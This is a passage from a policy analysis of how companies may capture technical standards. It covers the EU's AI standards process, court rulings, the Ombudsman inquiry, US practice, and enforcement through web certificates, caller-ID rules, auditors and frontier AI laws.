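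Both explanations can be true, because a common standard can be strict or lenient. A company that cared only about having one text would be equally happy if ISO adopted the stricter European version. The push was for ISO/IEC 42001 instead, which gives the critics some support but is not conclusive, because ISO/IEC 42001 already existed and the European standard did not. It would be a better test if SC 42 considered adopting EN 18286 or revising ISO/IEC 42001 to match it. Companies that then opposed the European requirements could no longer say they only wanted a single standard.

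### Governments choose forums too

The Commission itself chose between forums when it left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly believing that American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. National voting at CEN and CENELEC limits foreign companies' influence but does not keep them out of the national committees.

China has become the most active participant in ISO and IEC combined. According to the United States Studies Centre, it increased its leadership positions in their technical committees between five and 17 times over two decades, depending on the position, while the American share stagnated or fell. The Chinese state has offered companies subsidies or tax credits for the experts they send and the proposals they submit. A Huawei executive chaired SC 42 when Corporate Europe Observatory investigated it, although the American standards body runs the subcommittee's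 secretariat.

The Centre found that China's rise in these bodies mostly matches its growing economy and output of innovation, and that European countries hold more posts than their own output would suggest. The rise therefore does not show that China has captured these bodies. Post counts are also weak evidence of whether a Chinese proposal was worse for the public than its rivals.

China has gone to other forums when they suited it better. In 2019, Huawei and its Chinese partners took a proposed redesign of the Internet Protocol to the ITU, where governments hold the formal vote. The IETF and several Western governments objected that the work belonged in the IETF, and the ITU did not adopt the proposal. At home, China can make a standard compulsory, as it did in 2025 with one on labelling AI-generated content.

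The United States has traditionally left standards to its companies, and its 2023 strategy still put industry in the lead. But the government has also put pressure on a forum it did not control. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code of Practice, Euronews (2025) reported. Two months earlier, the White House had threatened tariffs in response to European fines on American technology companies. An American developer that wanted a weaker Code could therefore threaten not to sign while its government threatened tariffs on EU exports, a combination available to no other participant in the drafting.

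## How public authorities check a privately written standard

If companies have captured a European standards committee, the European Commission can still block its standard by refusing to cite it in the Official Journal. Whether it would do so depends on what its reviewers look for and how much they know about who wanted each clause.

### James Elliott and the status of private standards

The Commission's responsibility for these texts became much clearer after a dispute about crushed stone. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells when exposed to air and moisture, and the floors and ceilings cracked. Repairs cost about 1.5 million euros. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard that reproduced a European harmonised one, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of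 Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret a text written by a private body.

In October 2016, the Court ruled that it could. The Commission requests a harmonised standard to put a law into practice, and that law limits what the standard may contain. The standard has legal effect only after the Commission publishes a reference to it. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but those that follow the standard gain a legal advantage. The Court concluded that such a standard forms part of EU law. It also said the Commission must subject standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

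The ruling meant that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract, so a supplier that meets a harmonised standard can still lose a contract case. The Court was interpreting a standard, and did not say whether it could strike one down for being too weak.

A later case suggests that judges would be reluctant to do so merely because industry had influenced the text. EU law limits the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. The ISO test machine leaves open the tiny holes in a cigarette's filter. Smokers partly cover these holes with their lips and fingers, so they inhale more than the machine measures. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking challenged the rule, but in 2022 the Court of Justice held that the tobacco industry's participation in the ISO work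 did not by itself make the rule invalid. The ruling fits the distinction between participation and capture, but it also means a challenger needs evidence of what the participants did.

### Public.Resource.Org and access to the text

For years, people who wanted to read a harmonised standard usually had to buy it. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards. Three covered toys, including chemistry sets, and one covered a test for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards body's copyright and commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

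The Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024. Under EU law on access to documents, an institution must refuse to disclose a document if doing so would harm someone's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The Court found such an interest here because harmonised standards are part of EU law, and the rule of law requires that people can read the law to know their rights and duties. For example, a parent who wants to check whether a chemistry set is safe needs to know what the standard requires.

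The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. Standards bodies have continued to resist free access. In late 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission over the release of European standards based on their texts.

Under the ruling, anyone can ask the Commission for the AI standard EN 18286, now that the Official Journal has cited it. But the final text does not show who wanted each clause or what the committee rejected. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, pointed out in April 2026 that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

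The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public interest the Court recognized does not extend to drafts or minutes. It also says it must refuse to disclose them because that would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

This is a defensible reading of a ruling about finished standards, but it gives the public a right to the text only once it is too late to change it. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, since anyone can comment on the draft through a national body. But the enquiry does not reveal whether an earlier draft contained a stricter test, or whose objection led the working group to drop it.

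### What CEN and CENELEC keep confidential

Under the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should stay within the participating organizations. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who said something, or who that person works for, without consent, unless the official minutes already include it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) directs readers who want details of any ongoing project to their national standards body.

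Part of the reason is commercial. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. Experts may still use their contributions elsewhere as long as this does not harm the joint work, so the copyright rules would not necessarily stop a company from publishing its own proposals. However, nothing obliges it to publish them.

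Both campaigners and retailers object to this. EuroCommerce (2025), which represents retailers, complained that outsiders cannot see why a working group made a technical choice, who contributed to it or what feedback the Commission gave. Retailers sell products that must meet these standards, and many are too small to send anyone to the meetings.

The Commission knows little about who writes the standards. It told the Ombudsman that JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. An official reading a draft may therefore know that a proposal came from an Irish expert but not that the expert works for Microsoft, unless someone mentions it in a meeting.

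Outsiders may struggle to obtain JTC 21's minutes, because EU law gives a right of access to documents that an institution holds. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials said that the committee's minutes go onto the platform after each meeting. Five members of the AI Office's compliance unit can open the committee's folders there. Yet when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a working group's minutes, the Commission replied that its department did not receive them directly. Officials can apparently read the minutes without the Commission treating them as documents it holds.

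Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's main law on standardization, obliges the European standards bodies to send the Commission any draft it requests. ETSI (2026) reported that it received no such request in 2025 from the Commission or anyone else entitled to make one. Officials may see drafts in other ways, so this does not show neglect. But the public gains little from this right if the Commission keeps the drafts confidential.

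### Four chances to stop a captured text

The Commission can intervene before, during and after the drafting.

| Stage | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Choose the subjects and set conditions | CEN and CENELEC may refuse |
| Drafting | Attend meetings, explain the AI Act and comment on drafts | Its officials do not write the text or vote |
| Before citation | Refuse to cite the standard | It cannot rewrite the standard |
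| After citation | Restrict or withdraw the citation after a formal objection | Only a member state or the European Parliament can object |

The request for AI standards also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society to take part. These reports can show that a group is missing, but they are less likely to show that a group attended throughout and had no influence on the standard.

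During drafting, the Commission relies mainly on the seven officials registered as observers. Five work in the AI Office's compliance unit. The other two, who deal with cybersecurity and with coordinating digital standards, are less active. The observers try to catch problems early. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards, it often rejected finished texts or sent them back for revision.

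Early advice also has a drawback. The unit that advises JTC 21 will help decide whether to cite the resulting standard, so its officials may have to reject a text they have spent years trying to improve. They probably understand the text better than a newcomer would, but they may find it harder to tell the committee that the whole approach was wrong.

In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the drafts at once. It found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Finding them is useful because a risk management standard that refers to a test in another document doesn't help much if that document lacks the test. But none of these problems directly concerns whether a limit was too lenient or whose interests it served.

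The final review will use the same checklist as the 2025 exercise. Besides the criterion on reproducible tests, the checklist says that a standard should:

- agree with EU legislation
- avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably
- leave no room for arbitrary choices
- set requirements for the product and its design, rather than for the company's competence or resources

Some of these criteria suit toys better than AI. A quality management standard has to set requirements for the company, because the AI Act's article on quality management does. The ban on interpreting the law is also hard to reconcile with the ban on arbitrary choices. If the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a committee that picks a number is arguably interpreting the law, but if it doesn't pick one, each provider is left to choose its own.

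### Can the reviewers judge the substance?

There are at least three ways companies could capture a standard for AI systems that look for tumours in X-rays. They could make it vague, telling providers to "use suitable measures of accuracy". They could make it lenient, letting a system miss 15% of tumours when the best products miss fewer than 5%. They could also make it needlessly expensive to meet, requiring every provider to test on a million scans of its own when only two companies have that many and a much smaller shared collection would work as well.

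The Commission would probably stop the vague text, because it leaves the provider free to choose and gives no verifiable result. The lenient text could pass, because its limit is clear and any laboratory can check it. A reviewer would object only if she knew what the best products could do. The expensive text is also clear and testable, and a reviewer looking for weak requirements might even welcome it.

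The Commission has some of the necessary expertise. The AI Office employs technical staff and can call on the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Using its own officials also avoids hiring consultants who may also work for the companies that wrote the standard. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for quality management, which shows that it can recognize an unsuitable text, even one that large companies want. But that mismatch was mostly legal and conceptual, so officials could find it by reading the standard next to the Act. They would need test data to find that a standard permits too high an error rate.

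The limits of the Commission's role matter at least as much as its expertise. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the procedure and meets the law's requirements. Reviewers therefore judge whether the standard is good enough under the Act, whereas the three-part test for capture also requires that the public be worse off than under a feasible alternative. If an early draft allowed a system to miss 5% of tumours and company experts raised the limit to 10% without a good reason, the final standard could be captured and still satisfy the Act.

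The Commission must also be realistically able to reject a standard. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, its own substitute for missing standards. It said it might issue guidance and would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered something inadequate. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. If a weak standard arrived that autumn, rejecting it would leave thousands of companies without a harmonised text to follow, so officials would be under strong pressure to accept it and hope for a better second edition.

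Formal objections offer a later chance to correct a mistake. One government objected that drivers of some earth-moving machines could not see people nearby, and in 2015 the Commission withdrew the presumption of conformity from the visibility requirements in the standard for those machines, leaving the rest in place. This is a sensible remedy for a single bad clause, but a consumer group that finds one in an AI standard must first persuade a government or the European Parliament to object. Companies can keep relying on the clause until the Commission decides.

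### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory tested the Commission's responsibility for all this in a complaint to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that standards with the force of EU law should follow the EU's principles of openness and accountability, and that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. It asked for four changes:

- publication of the experts' affiliations
- a duty on consultants to name their clients
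- public minutes and working documents
- a better balance of interests

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September with 13 questions to the Commission, which she published in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the committee would have to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also challenged the Commission's statement that January that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produced or how. The statement seemed hard to reconcile with the Court's demand for detailed monitoring.

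In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission moved some way towards her position but rejected the main demands for openness. It said the quotation was incomplete, and fully accepted that it had to monitor the process and assess the result. It also listed what it had changed after James Elliott, including new guidance for officials on checking standards and a new template for requests.

One of its arguments was that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies responsible for their own procedures. That is true for most standards they write, but it is less persuasive for those the Commission requests, partly pays for and then turns into law. The Commission already attaches conditions to its requests, such as the six-monthly reports, so it can ask for more even though the two bodies are private.

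The Commission also cited commercial interests and, in its earlier answers to the campaigners, data protection. Free working drafts might reduce sales of the finished standard, but a list of the experts' employers is much less likely to. Experts' names are personal data, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone. 3GPP has published its meeting records for years, and companies still send engineers to its meetings.

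Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to have conflict-of-interest rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on laws and policies. The Commission replied that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with much of the expertise the committee needs.

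This is a good reason not to exclude companies, but it is not a reason to refuse the request to disclose whom the experts work for. The Commission already requires people appointed to its own expert groups in a personal capacity to declare their interests and act independently. Organizations, and people who represent a shared interest, can openly argue their case if they appear in the EU's register of lobbyists. A similar rule for JTC 21 would let a Microsoft engineer openly represent Microsoft.

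On 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman said that important issues remained after the Commission's detailed reply. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, was working to increase civil society's participation, and puts standards through a "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. But she stressed that openness matters in any procedure that produces measures central to carrying out EU law, and suggested that the Commission use its existing means to encourage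 the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent.

The decision clears the Commission of maladministration, a narrower question than whether companies captured a standard. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. She also had little evidence of how the review worked in practice when she made her finding about it, because the Official Journal had cited only one of the requested AI standards, six weeks before her decision.

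Suggestions from the Ombudsman do not bind the Commission either. The Commission could still act on them without a new law, for example by making its next request or its funding conditional on a list of participants' employers. The regulation it has proposed to replace the 2012 one could include a firmer duty. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses the revision from the IT sector's point of view.

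### How the United States does it

American policy relies more on how a standards body works than on a central review of its text. Since 1996, federal law has required agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that chooses its own standard has to explain why to the White House budget office.

Under the US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119, a consensus body should be open to interested parties, and no single interest should dominate its decisions. Participants should have enough time to study drafts, access to one another's objections, and a way to appeal. Government employees may join the committees as voting members, unlike the Commission's observers in JTC 21.

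ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies, generally expects no interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that votes on a safety standard, so that the committee is balanced. Company employees made up 54 of the 143 JTC 21 participants that Corporate Europe Observatory identified, seven more than a one-third limit would allow. The comparison is rough, because ANSI counts companies that make a product separately from companies that use it, and JTC 21's experts do not hold the final votes.

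These expectations are weaker than they look. The circular gives outsiders no right to sue, and agencies may use standards from consortia that do not meet its criteria. A balanced committee can still defer to the only members who have data, as the second invented committee did when it dropped its pathogen test on the developers' word.

A stronger check applies when an agency writes a private standard into a binding rule. The agency normally has to publish the proposal, take public comments and answer the important ones, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency's reasoning is poor. The agency can adopt only a specific edition, so if the standards body later weakens the text, the law does not change until the agency repeats this procedure. The same requirement also leaves old editions in force for years, which would be a serious problem for tests of frontier models.

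The US Constitution also limits how much power Congress or an agency can give a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, the Court upheld a scheme that let coal producers propose prices but left the decision to a public commission. It applied much the same idea in 2025, when it allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's calculations of what phone carriers owe to a subsidy fund, because the agency kept the final say.

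Horse racing shows how much that final say can matter. In 2020, Congress let a private authority write national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it preferred a different one. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this gave the private authority too much power, and Congress then allowed the agency to change the rules itself. Like the agency before that change, the European Commission can reject a harmonised standard that falls short of the law but cannot improve one that meets it. The legal problem is less acute in Europe because harmonised standards are formally voluntary.

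An agency with the power to overrule an industry standard may still struggle to use that power. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission must generally defer to a voluntary standard if it deals adequately with a danger and companies are likely to follow it. In 2022, the agency decided that the manufacturers' standard for custom-made window blinds failed this test because long cords were still strangling young children, and it issued a binding rule. The manufacturers sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court threw the rule out. The court found that the agency had not let the public comment on the accident data it relied on, had made mistakes in weighing costs against benefits, and had, without good reason, given companies too little time to comply.

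The manufacturers had meanwhile tightened their own standard, which took effect in 2024, so the threat of a rule probably did some good. The agency could make that threat because it had years of records showing how children had died. A regulator overruling a weak standard on catastrophic AI risks would have to persuade a court without comparable records.

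## Who enforces a standard

Standards bodies write standards but rarely punish anyone for ignoring them. The IETF cannot fine a network operator, and ISO does not issue certificates for its own standards. In telecoms, on the internet and in product safety, compliance has instead come from goodwill, companies that control access to a market, the law, and outside auditors.

### Goodwill: filtering forged addresses

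Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, but the sender can forge it. An attacker can send thousands of small requests in a victim's name, and the servers that answer flood the victim with much larger replies. In 2000, the IETF recommended that network operators discard packets with forged addresses before they leave the network. CAIDA (2018), a research group that measures the internet, calls this advice "notoriously incentive-incompatible" because the operator does the work while other networks get most of the benefit.

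Compliance is still uneven 25 years later. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 did not filter, about the same share as in an estimate from the Internet Society (2013).

Newer figures look much worse but depend heavily on the method. In *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of test in January 2026. Of 2,648 networks using the older type of internet address, 85.8% showed no outgoing filter in any test. This share is probably too high, because one of the methods can only detect networks that fail to filter. For the newer type of address, volunteers ran every test from inside the network, and only 12.9% of 481 networks consistently failed to filter.

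Peer pressure seems to help a little. Members of MANRS, a voluntary scheme for network security, filtered consistently in 37.5% of cases, compared with 10.1% for other networks. But only 1.6% of networks have joined, and careful operators may be more likely to join. CAIDA also names offenders on operators' mailing lists every month. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), which covers the United States and Canada, found no improvements that month and lists a network that CAIDA first caught in September 2016.

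Safety tests for frontier AI also mostly benefit people other than the developer who runs them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, had counted 12 published frameworks by 2025. That is a better record than address filtering has, probably because there are few frontier developers and because journalists notice when one breaks a promise. However, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company ran a test properly than whether it published a framework.

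### Gatekeepers: certificates for websites

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. They agree on minimum rules with the browser makers in a consortium, the CA/Browser Forum. But each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to trust. The forum does not make that decision, as DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, points out. If a major browser stops trusting an authority, visitors to its customers' websites see a full-page warning, and the customers leave.

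Browser makers have used this power against authorities of every size. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on about 300,000 Google users, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

Symantec was a much harder target, because it had issued almost a third of the web's valid certificates. In March 2017, Google's engineers said that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty, but Google held firm. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert that year, and Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018.

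Google's *Sustaining digital certificate security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject Entrust's new certificates from 12 November, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, rather than a break-in. Wilkinson's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) expressed disappointment on Entrust's behalf and said the company was committed to improvement. According to PPC Land's *Chrome and Mozilla to distrust Entrust TLS certificates in late 2024*, Mozilla's Firefox followed at the end of November.

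The enforcers here were incumbents, and Google had a conflict of interest. It makes the most popular browser and has run its own certificate authority since 2017, so it was judging its competitors. Mozilla's decision suggests that the case against Entrust was sound, because Mozilla makes a browser but does not sell certificates.

Browser makers have also gone further than the forum's consensus. In 2019, all seven browser makers that voted wanted to limit new certificates to about 13 months, so that a stolen one would soon expire. Most of the authorities voted no, and the proposal failed. Apple then imposed the limit through its own browser in 2020, and the authorities had to comply. Incumbents had disproportionate influence, but they used it to make the rule stricter. They had good reason to, because a false certificate harms the browser's own users, while the authorities and website owners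 carry most of the burden of preventing it.

### Who could be the gatekeeper for frontier AI?

Several kinds of company could refuse to deal with a frontier developer that ignores a safety standard.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | Independence from developers | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud providers | Computing power | Low. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build models themselves and have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI | Some developers own their data centres |
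| App stores | Distribution on phones | Low for Google. Higher for Apple, though it uses Google's models | Developers also sell through websites and directly to businesses |
| Insurers | Liability cover | High | Little data on serious accidents |
| Large buyers, including governments | Contracts | Usually high | Few rival suppliers |

Cloud providers come closest to having a browser maker's power to enforce a standard, but they lack its incentives. Google lost little when Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates. A cloud provider that stopped serving a frontier developer would lose one of its largest customers and perhaps much of the value of its investment in that developer. Because the big cloud providers also build models, a lenient standard would save them money too.

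Insurers are more independent, but many have avoided the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. An insurer that does offer cover can demand a safety test. This may work well for common harms such as bad medical advice, but it works less well for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most 1 billion dollars, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs 1 billion or 500 billion.

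Among buyers, governments may be the most promising enforcers of a standard, since they can act together and have a duty to protect the public. But an agency that wants the most capable model may buy it even if a required test is missing.

A gatekeeper also has to know when someone has broken the rules. Browser makers require certificate authorities to record certificates in public logs, which anyone can search for mistakes. Frontier AI has no comparable log of safety tests, so a gatekeeper would need reliable reports from somebody else. Acting on those reports would also be more disruptive. A website that loses its certificate can buy another the same day, but a hospital that has built its software around one model cannot replace it that quickly.

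### Law: caller identification

Telephone fraudsters often fake the number that appears on a victim's screen. To make this harder, engineers at the IETF and ATIS, an American telecom industry association, wrote a set of standards known as STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call begins adds a digital signature and one of three grades. Grade A means the company knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but has not verified that right, and grade C means it can confirm neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call.

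Congress made this compulsory through the TRACED Act of 2019. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to comply from June 2021 and gave many small ones until June 2023 (FCC, 2025). FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that companies must follow three ATIS standards at a minimum, which makes a private body's standards legally binding.

Adoption has grown but remains incomplete. The software company TransNexus measures how many calls still carry a signature when they arrive. The share rose from 44.4% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* to 54.8% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest so far. In 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers carried a signature, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*. This is partly because signatures do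 not work on older telephone networks.

The number of automated calls has hardly changed. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received 45.9 billion in 2020 (Fortune, 2021). Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives 52.5 billion for 2025, of which nearly 30 billion were scams or unwanted sales calls. The total for the year to July 2026 was 48.7 billion, the lowest 12-month figure since September 2022 (ConsumerAffairs, *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July*, 2026). The pandemic reduced calls in early 2020, so comparing later years with 2020 makes them look worse. Nobody knows how many calls there would have been without the law.

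Still, the scheme has an obvious weakness. Phone companies grade their own customers' calls, and they earn money from each call they carry, including the fraudulent ones. The FCC cites one firm's finding that 48% of illegal calls carry grade A. In 2024, Lingo Telecom gave that grade to 3,978 calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. TransNexus found that in August 2026, the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls gave 71% of those calls an A.

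The FCC believes the main cause of false grades is that the rules do not say precisely what a company must do before it gives an A. The standard was still vague after it became law, so honest companies had to guess what it required, and dishonest ones could use the vagueness as an excuse.

The industry also controlled enforcement, through a Governance Authority it set up to decide which companies may sign calls. The authority's chair comes from the cable company Charter and its vice-chair from Microsoft. STI-GA (2026) reports that in 2025, 99 companies lost their signing rights for not paying fees, and another 99 lost them for not supplying the revenue data used to calculate fees. According to the FCC, the authority has never permanently removed a company on its own initiative for any other reason. The authority told the FCC that some companies accused of false grading had corrected the problem.

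This does not necessarily mean that the authority protected its members, since a false grade takes an investigation to prove and is harder to establish than an unpaid bill. But the worst offenders were not hard to find. One company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed.

When the FCC introduced the scheme, it declined to supervise the authority. In May 2026, it proposed requiring the authority to vet applicants, act on evidence of abuse from any source and report on its enforcement every three months. In November, the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to American phone numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026).

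Frontier AI could easily repeat this pattern. Suppose a law required developers to follow a standard that let them grade their own models as "safe", "probably safe" or "unknown". Almost every model would get a grade, and the law would appear to be working. But the value of the grades would depend on how precisely the standard defined them and whether someone independent checked them.

### What the laws on frontier AI require

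As of December 2026, four laws could give a standard for frontier AI some legal force.

| Law | When it applies | How a standard comes in | Who would write the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | A harmonised standard, once there is one; the Code of Practice until then | European standards bodies; independent experts wrote the Code |
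| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers must describe how they incorporate standards and industry best practice | NIST, ISO and IEC for standards; largely the developers for best practice |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Auditors will need criteria to audit against | Still open |

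The AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents from a provider of a general-purpose model, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the provider's software interface or to the source code. It can order the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU held back fines for these providers for a year after their duties took effect in August 2025, according to a timeline by European Parliament Research. The Commission can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

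None of these powers depends on a standard, because the AI Office enforces the Act itself. The Office is also independent of the developers, unlike most possible private gatekeepers. But without a precise standard, a company can argue that its own test was good enough.

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and follow what it has published. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

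A standard therefore binds a Californian developer mainly to the extent that the developer writes it into its own framework. If a company promises to follow a particular test method and later skips a step, the attorney general could sue it for breaking its promise. A rival whose framework says only that it "considers relevant standards" would be much harder to sue, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

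California's law also refers to "industry-consensus best practices." No formal standard yet specifies how a frontier developer should test for dangerous abilities, so the most detailed guidance will often come from the Frontier Model Forum, where only developers have a vote. California has not made that guidance compulsory, but the law gives it a role even though the Forum's drafters never had to defend it before a balanced committee.

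New York lawmakers modelled the final version of the RAISE Act closely on California's law. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit could reveal a skipped test that no outsider would otherwise notice. Its value will depend on what the auditors measure a developer against. If they use only the developer's own framework, one that promises little could pass every year.

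### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay the firms that audit them, so an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did.

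For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

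The market for website certificates has had the same trouble. DigiNotar had passed its audits before the break-in. In 2016, Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates to avoid a security rule, and said it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. This gave auditors a reason to be strict, because a lenient one could lose all its clients in the field at once. An AI regulator could create the same incentive by publishing a list of auditors whose work it accepts.

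Auditors' incentives could be worse in frontier AI than in Gujarat. An auditor with five clients of equal size would lose 20% of its income if one left, and few other companies need the same service. Auditors also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would face the same pressure, and government audits of them would help only if officials repeated some of the tests themselves, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

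Even an honest auditor can miss the danger if the standard has them check the wrong thing. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland checked the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about each visit in advance. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, although it must act on signs that something is wrong.

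### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are also about management systems. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 covering four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for its Copilot office assistant that year.

Each certificate lists the activities it covers and shows only that the company's management of them met the standard. The auditor normally returns every year for a shorter check and repeats the full audit after three years. A customer can reasonably conclude from the certificate that somebody is in charge of AI risks and keeps records.

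The certificate does not show whether any model is safe, and it covers only the activities named in its scope. A company could hold a certificate for a cloud service while training its next model in a part of the business that no auditor has visited.

Auditors face some checks. ANAB, an American body that supervises certifiers, accredits Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic. In 2025, ISO and IEC published a standard for auditors of AI management systems. These checks make a careless audit less likely, but they do not change what ISO/IEC 42001 requires the auditor to look for, and the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

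### More force makes capture more profitable

Suppose deleting one test from a standard would save a developer $20 million a year. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will make the developer run the test, the deletion is worth $2 million a year on average. If compliance is certain, it is worth the full $20 million, and the developer can justify spending ten times as much to influence the committee. Stronger enforcement therefore gives the developer more reason to try to remove the test, even if the test is equally useful in both cases.

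Some of the earlier cases fit this reasoning. The steel companies paid for 230 new voters because cities copied the electrical code into law. The dispute over Microsoft's document format grew so intense partly because governments wanted to buy software that used open standards. The evidence from AI is weaker so far. Several frontier developers have largely stayed away from the formal committees, which makes sense while those committees write nothing that directly binds them. If the Commission requests a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, these companies will have a much stronger reason to take part.

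The rules for website certificates are an exception. They gained great force and still became stricter, because the browser makers, who had the most power, suffered when certificate authorities broke them. Companies try harder to influence a standard when it has more force, and whether they push to strengthen or weaken it depends on who pays for compliance. Frontier developers would pay for most safety tests themselves, so their position is closer to that of the certificate authorities than that of the browser makers.

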